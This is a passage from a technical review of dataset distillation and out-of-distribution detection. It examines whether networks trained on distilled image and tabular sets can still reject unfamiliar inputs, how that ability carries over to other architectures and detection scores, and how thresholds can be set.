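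Detection became significantly worse when a separate experiment replaced the distilled outliers with the same number of randomly selected ones. This supports optimising the outliers, for both real and corrupted images. It also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that real images can interfere with distilled ones. Distilled images have a peculiar look. If the outliers in the training set are undistilled, a network could satisfy the outlier term by giving low-confidence predictions for any image without that look, including real photographs of classes it should recognise, such as cats. Optimising both sets together would remove this shortcut, because the outer level evaluates the network on real images of both kinds.

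### When outliers are a labelled class

Another study, *Tab-Distillation* (Herurkar, Raue and Dengel, 2024), reports results that look much better. It distilled six financial tables whose rows were already labeled "inlier" or "outlier". In the fraud tables, the outliers are fraudulent transactions. Outliers make up 0.17% of the rows in Credit Fraud but almost a quarter in Adult Data, a census table.

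They used distribution matching to learn 10, 50 or 100 synthetic rows for each label, so the distilled sets were balanced even when the originals were extremely lopsided. They trained small networks on the synthetic rows, tested them on real ones, and averaged the results over five runs. In nearly every comparison, distilled rows beat the same number of real rows picked at random or by either of two standard selection methods.

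Reportedly, 200 synthetic rows can outperform hundreds of thousands of real ones. Mean accuracy here is the average of accuracy on inliers and accuracy on outliers, so guessing scores 0.5. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how well a model ranks outliers above inliers across all thresholds.

| Table | Outliers | Mean accuracy, full | Mean accuracy, distilled | PR-AUC, full | PR-AUC, distilled |
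|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Default | 22.10% | 0.664 | 0.671 | 0.455 | 0.504 |
| Credit Fraud | 0.17% | 0.865 | 0.939 | 0.799 | 0.779 |
| Census Income | 6.21% | 0.761 | 0.791 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Adult Data | 23.90% | 0.790 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.693 |
| Bank Marketing | 11.20% | 0.810 | 0.853 | 0.618 | 0.621 |
| IEEE Fraud | 3.50% | 0.501 | 0.657 | 0.408 | 0.217 |

Distilled data gave higher mean accuracy on all six tables but higher PR-AUC on only two. The IEEE Fraud results show why. The network trained on the full data saw almost entirely legitimate transactions, so it classified nearly everything as legitimate and found just 1% of the fraud. Its mean accuracy was no better than guessing. Yet its PR-AUC was nearly twice that of the network trained on distilled data, so it was better at ranking transactions by how suspicious they were. With a lower threshold, it would have caught much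 more fraud without any distillation.

Herurkar and colleagues attribute the improvement to balanced classes and to synthetic outliers that cover more of the outlier space. They also compared their sets with SMOTE, which balances a table by adding synthetic outliers between existing ones, and TomekLinks, which removes inliers right next to outliers. Distillation again had the highest mean accuracy on every table, but SMOTE or TomekLinks had a higher PR-AUC on four of the six. Results also varied with the type of classifier trained on the distilled rows. On Census Income, PR-AUC was 0.531 for a decision tree, 0.132 for a random forest and 0.402 for the original type of network.

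Even a clear win would be weak evidence about OOD detection, because the task is much easier. The test data contains the same kind of fraud as the training data, and the distillation objective includes correctly labeled examples of it. The equivalent for images would be to add an eleventh class of house numbers to a CIFAR-10 classifier and then test it on more house numbers. TrustDD has to handle outliers from datasets it never trained on. Posing the same problem with financial tables would require leaving out one type of fraud during distillation and testing whether the trained network still flags it.

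## Does rejection carry over to other network architectures?

All the results for images so far come from ConvNets trained on sets that another ConvNet helped to make. People who receive a distilled set will often want to train a different network on it, such as a ResNet or a transformer, and a gain that disappears on other networks is of little use to them. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) argues that fairness improvements which don't transfer may be artefacts of one architecture. There is only one direct test of whether rejection transfers. In that test, rejection on other networks got worse with an ordinary distilled set but improved with distilled outliers, although the outliers lowered accuracy.

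### How a distilled set fits one network

Matching methods optimize synthetic images for their effect on a particular network. Gradient matching with a three-layer ConvNet compares gradients only in those three layers, so it doesn't measure how the images would affect a deeper network such as ResNet-18. The optimized images can contain patterns that produce useful weight updates in the ConvNet but do little to train the deeper network.

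Normalisation layers are a more specific cause. These layers rescale a network's internal values to keep training stable, and the standard ConvNet uses a kind called instance normalisation. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{IN}(z)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\beta$$

Here $z$ is one channel of one image's features, $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are its mean and standard deviation over all positions in the image, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. If every pixel value doubles, $z-\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ both double, because the convolution before the normalisation is linear, and their ratio stays the same. The ConvNet's output therefore barely changes, so distilling through it barely constrains the overall contrast of a synthetic image.

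Other networks preserve differences in contrast between images. Batch normalisation, the usual alternative, takes its mean and standard deviation over a whole batch, so an image with unusual contrast still stands out from the rest. A network without normalisation doesn't adjust for contrast at all.

*Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (2022), which introduced FRePo, measured how much accuracy depends on these choices. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at IPC=10. DSA, DM and MTT distilled through a ConvNet with instance normalisation, while FRePo used a wider one with batch normalisation.

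| Method | Own ConvNet | ConvNet, no normalisation | ResNet, batch norm. | VGG, batch norm. | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 53.2% | 36.4% | 34.1% | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| DM | 49.2% | 35.2% | 35.5% | 41.2% | 34.9% |
| MTT | 64.4% | 41.6% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| FRePo | 65.5% | 65.5% | 57.7% | 59.4% | 61.9% |

Removing the normalisation from the ConvNet lowered DSA's score by almost 17 points. FRePo's images trained the unnormalised network just as well as the normalised one, so the difficulty of training that network doesn't alone explain the drop. MTT led DM by 15 points on its own ConvNet, but DSA, DM and MTT were within a point of each other on AlexNet, which also has no normalisation here.

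### Other causes of the accuracy loss

Large networks may just need more images. *DC-BENCH* (2022), a benchmark of distillation methods, found that all of them lost accuracy on other architectures, and none did well on ResNet-152, a very deep network. But ResNet-152 also did badly when trained on small random samples of real photographs, reaching only 45.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300 images per class and 70.29% with 1,000. Some of the loss on transfer would therefore occur with any tiny training set.

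A ResNet does not always learn best from images distilled through a ResNet, so overfitting to one architecture cannot fully explain how well distilled sets work across networks. *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2023), whose method is called IDM, reports that on CIFAR-10 at IPC=10, a ResNet reached 39.0% accuracy when trained on images distilled through a ResNet, but 44.6% on images distilled through a ConvNet. The ConvNet's images also worked best for AlexNet and VGG. The paper attributes this to complex networks being harder to optimise through and giving noisier features.

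There is still good evidence that distilled images contain patterns specific to one network. In *DIVER*, Xia, Shu and colleagues (2026) passed MTT images of ten ImageNet classes through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it without some of the fine detail. The ConvNet's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 31.6%, while the average over other architectures rose from 16.1% to 21.8%. The lost detail had apparently helped the ConvNet and hurt the others.

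Xia and colleagues also compared images distilled by MTT with random photographs on ImageFruit at IPC=10. Averaged over five unseen networks, including a vision transformer, the distilled images gave 18.9% and the photographs 19.6%, a difference well within the spread. The same distilled images gave 35.3% on the ConvNet.

### Newer methods and transformers

Some newer methods lose less accuracy on other architectures. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation*, modified IDM to match averages in a curved feature space that gives more weight to typical images. On CIFAR-10 at IPC=10, accuracy was 61.3% on ConvNet and 56.8% to 58.6% on AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The loss was 3 to 5 points, compared with 5 to 8 for the original IDM.

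Accuracy can still drop when a distilled dataset is used to train a different architecture from the one it was distilled through. In *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind TrustDD, distilled CIFAR-10 through ResNet-18 at IPC=10. Accuracy was 54.5% on ResNet-18 but only 38.4% to 46.0% on five other convolutional networks. ResNet-50 reached 40.2% on this set and 52.7% on one distilled through ResNet-50. The student and the number of images were the same in both cases, so a need for more data can't explain the difference. But a mismatch between architectures isn't always harmful. On ImageWoof, a set of dog breeds, ResNet-50 did better with images distilled through ResNet-18 (40.5%) than with its own (34.0%).

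The same study tested a small transformer, DeiT-Ti, using a teacher's class probabilities as labels. At IPC=50 on ImageNet-1K, DeiT-Ti reached 37.3% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for ResNet-18 and 65.2% for ResNet-101. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 19.9%, while both ResNets exceeded 50%. The study gives no full-data accuracy for DeiT-Ti, so it's unclear how much of this gap comes from distillation.

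The choice of teacher also affects accuracy. In *HIERAMP* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained on ten distilled images per ImageNet-1K class reached 44.6% accuracy with a ResNet-18 teacher and 38.7% with an EfficientNet-B0 teacher. *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* (2025) includes another transformer, Swin, among its test networks. All of these studies report accuracy, but none tests whether the networks can reject unfamiliar inputs.

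### The one test of rejection

In the TrustDD paper, Ma and colleagues used DSA with a ConvNet to distill CIFAR-10 to 50 images per class. They then trained AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on the ordinary distilled set and on sets that also included distilled outliers, which were either real outliers or pseudo-outliers made by corrupting training images. They used maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the out-of-distribution score.

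| Network | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, real | AUROC, pseudo | Accuracy, no outliers | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, pseudo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 66.08 | 73.74 | 76.75 | 60.55 | 59.01 | 60.22 |
| AlexNet | 61.05 | 79.82 | 89.54 | 56.23 | 56.88 | 58.36 |
| VGG-11 | 58.37 | 79.30 | 88.65 | 55.02 | 58.08 | 56.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.30 | 77.08 | 81.13 | 50.00 | 50.44 | 51.25 |

Without outliers, changing the network reduced rejection more than accuracy. AlexNet kept 91% of the ConvNet's above-chance accuracy but only 69% of its above-chance AUROC. VGG-11 kept 89% and 52%, and ResNet-18 kept 79% and 70%. The loss of accuracy doesn't predict the loss of rejection very well, since ResNet-18 was the least accurate of the three new networks but had a slightly higher AUROC than the other two.

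With outliers, the pattern reversed. Pseudo-outliers raised AUROC by 11 points on ConvNet, 20 on ResNet-18, 28 on AlexNet and 30 on VGG-11. With either kind of outlier, ConvNet became the worst of the four at rejection but remained the most accurate, so whatever usually links accuracy to rejection can't explain this result.

The result also shows that the distilled images can support much better rejection than ConvNet learned from them. AlexNet reached 89.54 on the same images, less than three points below the full-data ConvNet's 92.25. The distilled ConvNet fell far short of the full-data ConvNet even with pseudo-outliers, but that gap is now weaker evidence that the distilled set had lost much of the information needed for rejection.

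ResNet-18's improvement over ConvNet is less certain. Ma and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve with known images as the positive class. ResNet-18 leads ConvNet by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on this measure when outliers are included, while AlexNet and VGG-11 lead ConvNet by 9 to 10 points with pseudo-outliers.

### Why would rejection improve on a new network?

Ma and colleagues call the pattern interesting but don't explain it. Perhaps outliers transfer between networks more easily than classes. A network needs fairly fine features to tell a cat from a dog, but any network can detect shuffled patches or speckle. This would explain why rejection still works on a different network, but not why it improves. If it is right, undistilled outliers should also work about as well as distilled ones on AlexNet, although they were significantly worse on ConvNet.

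Instance normalisation could explain the improvement. Speckle never darkens a pixel, so it makes the image brighter as well as noisier. ConvNet's first normalisation layer removes most of the overall brightening, but a network without normalisation can use both the brightness and the noise to detect outliers. AlexNet has no normalisation in the FRePo paper, and it had the highest AUROC here, but Ma and colleagues don't say which normalisation their AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 used. If this explanation is right, a ConvNet without normalisation should reject nearly as well as AlexNet when trained on the same set, and most of the gain should come from the speckled outliers. The ConvNet trained on the full data is evidence against this explanation, because it reached 92.25 with instance normalisation. However, losing the brightness cue may matter only when outliers are few.

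Pooling is another possible explanation. ConvNet averages neighbouring values after each convolution, which smooths fine detail. Networks that keep more of this detail may be better at detecting pixel-level artefacts in resized test images. If so, the improvement should be large on Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN and small on Places365, much as it was for pseudo-outliers on CIFAR-100. Ma and colleagues publish only each network's average over the five test collections, but testing their trained models on each collection separately could settle the question without any new distillation. If the gain did come from resized images, it would be weak evidence that the networks are better at rejecting unfamiliar objects.

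Adding the outliers also doubles the training set, from 500 images to 1,000, and larger networks may benefit more from extra images of any kind. The accuracy results are weak evidence for this, since adding outliers raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3 points on the three new networks and lowered it slightly on ConvNet. Those gains are much smaller than the AUROC gains of 16 to 30 points, so I expect the larger training set to explain only a small part of the improvement in AUROC. Training the same networks on 1,000 distilled images of known classes would show how much.

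With pseudo-outliers, AlexNet and VGG-11 lead ConvNet by about 12 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. ResNet-18's 3-point lead over ConvNet with real outliers could be, and there are no standard deviations to help judge it. Results can be noisy on networks not used for distillation. In the FRePo paper, the standard deviation of DSA's accuracy was 0.8 points on ConvNet and 2.3 on AlexNet.

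### Missing comparisons

The largest gap is the lack of full-data references for AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Without them, even the fall in AUROC on the ordinary set is ambiguous. If a full-data AlexNet had an AUROC of 70, the distilled one, at 61.05, would retain 55% of its above-chance performance. That is almost the same as ConvNet's 54%, so AlexNet would be a weaker detector even when trained on the full data. If the full-data figure were 85, retention would be 32% and the set would have transferred badly.

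Each network needs its own reference. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared ordinary networks with versions trained by knowledge distillation. With a score based on nearest neighbours, distillation improved detection by 26.95% for ResNet-50 but worsened it by 8.96% for DeiT-B, a transformer.

The rejection test also covers only DSA on CIFAR-10. Trajectory matching may not show the same fall without outliers or the same rise with them, because MTT's accuracy depends more heavily on its own ConvNet and the TESLA set behaved very differently from the DSA set on noise.

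Ma and colleagues also did not test a transformer or a pretrained network. Pretraining would make the results harder to interpret, because a network pretrained on a million photographs may already recognise many of the test objects that are meant to be unfamiliar. A fair test would need to fine-tune the same pretrained network once on the distilled set and once on the full data, then compare the two versions on outlier classes that were absent from pretraining.

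## Does rejection carry over to other detection scores and thresholds?

Nearly all the results so far use one detection score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), and most are AUROC figures, which don't require a threshold. In practice, someone training on a distilled set has to choose both a score and a threshold. The choice of score changes how much distilled outliers seem to help, and some of the strongest scores need reference data that a distilled set may not be able to provide. Setting the threshold requires real images.

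### Scores computed from the logits

MSP ignores the overall level of the logits. Two common alternatives keep it. The maximum logit score is simply the largest logit. The energy score, proposed by Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all of them:

$$S_{\max}(x)=\max_c z_c(x)\qquad\qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_{c}e^{z_c(x)}$$

Strictly, the energy is the negative of the second quantity. The sign is flipped here so that a high score means a familiar input, as with MSP. The three scores are closely related, since the logarithm of MSP equals $S_{\max}-S_{\text{energy}}$.

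Suppose one input has logits of 10, 0 and 0, and another has 2, −8 and −8. Each logit of the second input is 8 lower, so the softmax probabilities are identical and MSP is 99.99% for both. The maximum logits are 10 and 2, and the energy scores are about 10 and 2, so a threshold of 5 on either score would separate the two inputs.

The level of the logits isn't always helpful, though. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 give an energy score of 6.10, while 5, 0 and 0 give only 5.01. The first input therefore scores as more familiar, even though the network gives all three classes equal probability. Energy works well only if known images tend to produce larger logits than outliers. Cross-entropy training encourages this by raising the correct logit on known images, but doesn't guarantee it.

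Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of energy over MSP with a CIFAR-10 image and a house number. The MSP scores are 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. MSP already ranks this pair correctly, so the much wider gap with energy doesn't improve AUROC. Across six outlier datasets, switching from MSP to energy raised average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%, but cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%.

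Energy doesn't improve FPR95 on every network. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two scores on another CIFAR-10 classifier. Energy again had a slightly higher average AUROC (90.00% against 89.83%), but its FPR95 was worse (48.24% against 37.21%).

### Distilled outliers help more with energy

Ma and colleagues tested all three scores on ConvNets trained on sets distilled with DSA at IPC=10. These are AUROC averages over the five real outlier collections:

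| Dataset | Distilled outliers | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 64.06 | 65.39 | 65.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Real | 71.30 | 73.00 | 73.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pseudo | 72.50 | 78.32 | 81.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 58.53 | 60.58 | 60.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | Real | 66.85 | 70.30 | 71.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pseudo | 72.66 | 76.44 | 77.74 |

With ordinary distillation, the choice of detection score makes little difference. Switching from MSP to energy adds 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, so MSP isn't the only cause of the poor rejection described earlier.

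On CIFAR-10, the gain from pseudo-outliers depends heavily on the detection score. They raise AUROC by 8.4 points with MSP and by 16.3 with energy. Real and pseudo-outliers are roughly tied with MSP, but pseudo-outliers lead by 8.5 points with energy. On CIFAR-100, pseudo-outliers lead by about 6 points with each of the three scores.

The formula for the outlier term suggests why energy might benefit. Substituting the softmax probabilities into the loss that TrustDD applies to outliers gives

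$$H(\mathcal{U};f(x))=S_{\text{energy}}(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}z_c(x)$$

The loss on an outlier is its energy score minus its average logit. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the energy score unless the average logit changes to compensate. The average logit probably changes little, because the gradients for the last layer's class weights sum to zero, so only weight decay can change the average of those weights. If this is right, the outlier term trains the energy score almost directly and MSP only indirectly. However, training with real outliers uses the same term, and there energy beat MSP by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10. Something about the pseudo-outliers must also matter, and Ma and colleagues don't investigate what.

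The distilled-data model's AUROC of 81.45 with the energy score is higher than the full-data model's 79.95, but the latter was measured with MSP. Ma and colleagues don't report the full-data model's energy results, so it is unknown how much of its performance with this score is kept after distillation. They also don't report FPR95 for energy, and a higher AUROC can come with more accepted outliers, as it did in Chen and colleagues' results.

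The test images are another reason for caution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark covering 40 detection methods, excludes resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because obvious artefacts make them too easy to detect. Ma and colleagues tested on both, which strengthens the earlier suspicion that part of the gain from pseudo-outliers comes from resizing artefacts.

### Scores that compare features

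Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers it passes to its final layer. They measure how far a new input's features are from those of known images, so they need a reference set.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of class $c$, and $N$ the number of reference images. The method computes one covariance matrix for all the classes and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class average:

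$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{x_i\in c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\max_c\;-\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Suppose known images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. An input 10 units from the class average in the first direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is unremarkable. If it is 10 units away in the second direction instead, the squared distance is 100, which is very unusual.

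The nearest-neighbour score does not use the covariance matrix. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) rescales every feature vector to length one, then measures the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest reference image. A larger distance means a less familiar input. The rescaling is essential because known images tend to have longer feature vectors, which can make them look far apart. On ImageNet, it reduced FPR95 from about 99% to 38%.

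Both methods usually take their reference images from the full training set. Someone who receives only a distilled set would have to use the distilled images instead. Ma and colleagues tested neither method, so the claims below about distilled reference sets are inferences.

### Can the distilled set be the reference?

Distilled datasets have too few images for the Mahalanobis distance. The ConvNet used for CIFAR-10 has three blocks, and each one halves the image's width and height, from 32 to 16, 8 and then 4. With 128 channels, that leaves 128 × 4 × 4 = 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix has to describe variation in 2,048 directions.

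At IPC=10, each class has ten images. Their differences from the class average sum to zero, so the tenth difference follows from the other nine and adds no new direction. Ten classes provide at most 10 × 9 = 90 directions, so the matrix has a rank of at most 90, and the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,958 directions. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the score can't be computed.

| Ten classes, 2,048 features | Images | Maximum rank |
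|---|---|---|
| IPC=1 | 10 | 0 |
| IPC=10 | 100 | 90 |
| IPC=50 | 500 | 490 |
| IPC=206 | 2,060 | 2,050, capped at 2,048 |

With one image per class, every image is its own class average, so the matrix is zero. The matrix could be inverted only with at least 206 images per class, far more than the distilled sets discussed so far have.

Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, describe the same problem for any dataset with fewer images than features. One remedy is to share a covariance matrix between classes, which the calculation above already does. They also reduced the number of features, first by average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, and then by principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions that account for most of the variation. Principal component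 analysis removed up to 90% of the features while keeping 99.5% of the variance.

Their tests used full datasets, but similar steps might help here. Averaging each ConvNet channel over its 16 positions would leave 128 features, which is few enough for an invertible matrix at IPC=50 but too many at IPC=10.

Another option is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha v I$$

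Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ is a typical variance and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The resulting matrix always has an inverse when $\alpha$ and $v$ are positive. But at IPC=10, the method would assign the same made-up variance to at least 1,958 directions. At IPC=1, it reduces to Euclidean distance from the one image in each class. Lee and colleagues found that Euclidean distance performed significantly worse than Mahalanobis distance on full data.

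Augmentation could supply some of the missing variation, since random crops and flips turn one image into many. But a covariance matrix estimated from those images would describe how one picture of a cat changes when cropped or flipped, which may have little to do with how pictures of different cats vary.

Whoever distils the data could instead compute $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$ from all the real images and send them with the distilled set. But these statistics describe the features of one particular network. The recipient trains a new network from different random weights, so its 17th feature has no reason to match the sender's 17th feature. The statistics would be useful only with the sender's trained network or with a fixed feature extractor that both sides use. They would also be large, since a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, nearly seven times as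 many numbers as 100 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

The nearest-neighbour score looks more practical because it needs no inverse. When Sun and colleagues reduced their ImageNet reference set to a random 1%, about ten images per class, FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%, and the best $k$ fell from 1,000 to 10. On CIFAR-10 they used $k=50$ with 50,000 images. The same proportion of 100 images is less than one, so $k=1$ would be the natural choice.

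However, their small reference set contained real photographs, and their network had trained on the full dataset. Distilled images can have pixel values that no photograph has, and a network trained on a distilled dataset has been fitted to those images. A photograph of a cat might therefore lie far from every distilled image of a cat. AUROC could still be good if outliers lay even farther away, but nobody has checked whether they do.

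If the recipient can have some real images, it would be sensible to try ten per class. The recipient could pass them through whatever network they train, which avoids having to match features between networks. At IPC=10, adding these images doubles the size of the set.

### No score wins everywhere

Even with full training data, the best score depends on the task. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports these AUROC values for ResNet classifiers, with near and far outliers averaged separately:

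| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 82.90 | 91.11 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 61.93 | 74.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

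ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. The nearest-neighbour score performs best of these five on CIFAR-10, but on near outliers for ImageNet-1K it is almost five points behind MSP.

Mahalanobis distance comes last in every column, but newer versions of it ranked well in a more recent comparison. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) tested 21 scores on eight classifiers, using as outliers 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. Versions of Mahalanobis distance that first rescale the features had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers. The test was very hard, though, and even the best combination of classifier and score accepted 64.4% of the outliers.

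How a network was trained also matters. In the ResNet-50 study by Krumpl and colleagues, the particular pairing of model and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did by itself. Training on distilled data is very unusual, so a ranking of scores from ordinary models may not apply.

Their results also suggest a weakness of MSP for distilled sets. On average, its AUROC was 90.72% when they compared outliers with correctly classified known images, but only 67.70% with misclassified ones. For the nearest-neighbour score, the figures were 89.13% and 83.96%. Overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. Applying these ResNet-50 figures to the CIFAR-10 accuracies before and after distillation at IPC=10 (85.72% and 51.74%) gives a drop of 7.8 points for MSP and 1.8 for nearest neighbours, solely because the classifier makes more mistakes. This is only an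 illustration, since a small ConvNet trained on distilled images won't have the same figures, but it is a reason to try a score that depends less on correct classification.

For models with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, but these are the scores that need reference images.

Tuning a score on outliers can also make it look better than it is. With SVHN as the outliers, Lee and colleagues raised AUROC from 93.92% for the simplest Mahalanobis score to 99.14% by adjusting the inputs and combining several layers, with weights learned from validation samples. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) argues that weights fitted to one outlier dataset may just recognise that dataset. The study held out entire outlier datasets and found that dataset identity accounted for most of the gain reported under the usual procedure. In any comparison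 of scores on distilled sets, settings such as $\alpha$ and $k$ should therefore be chosen without using the test collections.

### Setting the threshold

A good AUROC shows that some threshold would work reasonably well, but not where to put it. The usual method is to score a sample of known images and place the threshold at the 5th percentile, so that about 95% of future known images pass. Published FPR95 figures make this look easy because they are calculated with a threshold set on the real test images, which someone with only a distilled set can't do.

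Suppose, generously, that the 100 images in a distilled set were ordinary photographs the network had never seen. The share of new images that pass would still vary with the sample, with a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{100}}\approx 0.022$$

or about two percentage points. A threshold meant to accept 95% could easily accept 92% or 98%. With ten images, even the lowest score is too high a threshold, because on average one new image in eleven would fall below it.

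Rozumnyi and colleagues use the same kind of calculation for 655 outliers, which gives a standard error of at most 1.95 points for FPR95 at a fixed threshold. They can treat the threshold as fixed because they set it on more than 48,000 real images, so the error in the acceptance rate is about 0.1 points.

Distilled images aren't a random sample of photographs, and this is probably a much bigger problem than their small number. The network has trained on them, often for many passes, so it is likely to be very confident about them. Suppose 95 of the 100 distilled images score above 0.98, while half of real test images score below 0.70. A threshold of 0.98 would then reject more than half of the images that the classifier is supposed to label. These numbers are invented, but the error would plausibly go in this direction for any score that training pushes up. More distilled images would reduce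 the random error without removing this bias.

The nearest-neighbour score has the same problem. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the score's threshold using distances between images in the reference set. If distilled images of the same class lie close together, the threshold will be too strict for real photographs.

TrustDD doesn't solve the problem of choosing a threshold either. It starts from a measure of risk that counts known images below a threshold $\delta$ and outliers above it, then replaces this measure with a loss that can be optimised by gradient descent and has no $\delta$. The finished set includes outliers, but a threshold that separates them from the distilled known images would again depend on images that the network has already fitted.

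Setting a threshold properly requires real images that the network hasn't trained on. *OpenOOD v1.5* reserves 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for validation and tests on the remaining 9,000. The standard error is about 0.7 points with 1,000 images and one point with 475. Excluding images used during distillation would be safest, since the synthetic pixels were optimised to suit them.

The images don't need class labels, but they should all belong to known classes. Otherwise, the percentile is computed over known-class images and outliers together. If 10% of the images a classifier receives are outliers, rejecting the lowest-scoring 5% would catch at most half of them.

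If the recipient can't have real images, the distiller could train several networks on the distilled set, find each one's threshold on held-out real images, and publish the average and the spread. This may work better for MSP, which always lies between $1/K$ and 1, than for energy, which has no fixed scale. The published threshold would apply only to networks built and trained the same way, so a recipient who changed the architecture would need a new one.

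## Do large-scale methods that use soft labels behave differently?

The published OOD tests of distilled image sets used two matching methods, DSA and TESLA. The leading methods for ImageNet-1K now make the images in one stage and label them in another, using class probabilities from a teacher network trained on the full dataset. These probabilities are soft labels, while a hard label names a single class. A student trained this way learns much from the labels, so it may reject unfamiliar inputs more like its teacher does. However, the papers on these methods report accuracy, and the evidence on rejection comes from knowledge distillation with full datasets.

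### Making images and labels separately

Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation*, trace this decoupled approach to a method called SRe2L, which has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the full dataset.
2. Keep the teacher fixed and adjust the synthetic pixels to suit it.
3. Augment the finished images and record the teacher's class probabilities for each augmented version.
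4. Train a student to reproduce those probabilities.

The second step minimises

$$-\log f_y(s)+\lambda\sum_{l}\Big(\big\lVert\mu_l(s)-\mu_l^{\mathcal{T}}\big\rVert+\big\lVert\sigma_l^2(s)-\sigma_l^{2,\mathcal{T}}\big\rVert\Big)$$

where $f_y(s)$ is the teacher's probability for the intended class $y$ of synthetic image $s$. The first term makes the teacher confident in that class. The second compares the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the features at each batch-normalisation layer $l$ with the averages that the teacher stored while training on real images. No student trains during this step, so the cost of the two-level problem disappears.

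Other methods use the same labelling but get their images differently. RDED cuts patches from real photographs, keeps the ones that the teacher classifies most easily, and stitches several into each image. D4M clusters the real images of each class and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from each cluster's centre. Minimax Diffusion fine-tunes a diffusion model to produce images that are typical of their class but different from one another. *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* uses a diffusion model without fine-tuning it. At each denoising step, it moves the image's features, as measured by the model's own network, closer to those of real training images.

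Soft labels can contain more numbers than the images. At IPC=10, distilled ImageNet-1K has 10,000 synthetic images. A student trained for 200 epochs with a new soft label for each augmented image uses two million labels of 1,000 probabilities each, or two billion numbers. The images, at 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels, contain about 1.5 billion. *Hard Labels In!* (2025) notes that stored soft labels often take up more space than the images. The alternative to storing them is to send the teacher with the images and compute the labels during training.

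Sending the teacher would also be a simple way to preserve the full-data model's rejection behavior exactly. The recipient could run the teacher on every input, reject those with a low score, and use the student to label the rest. This would need more computation and memory than the student alone.

### Random photographs with the same labels

If the labels carry so much information, the synthetic images may matter less. Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested this in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* by giving a teacher model's soft labels to randomly chosen training photographs. On ImageNet-1K, this performed comparably to the best distillation methods of the time.

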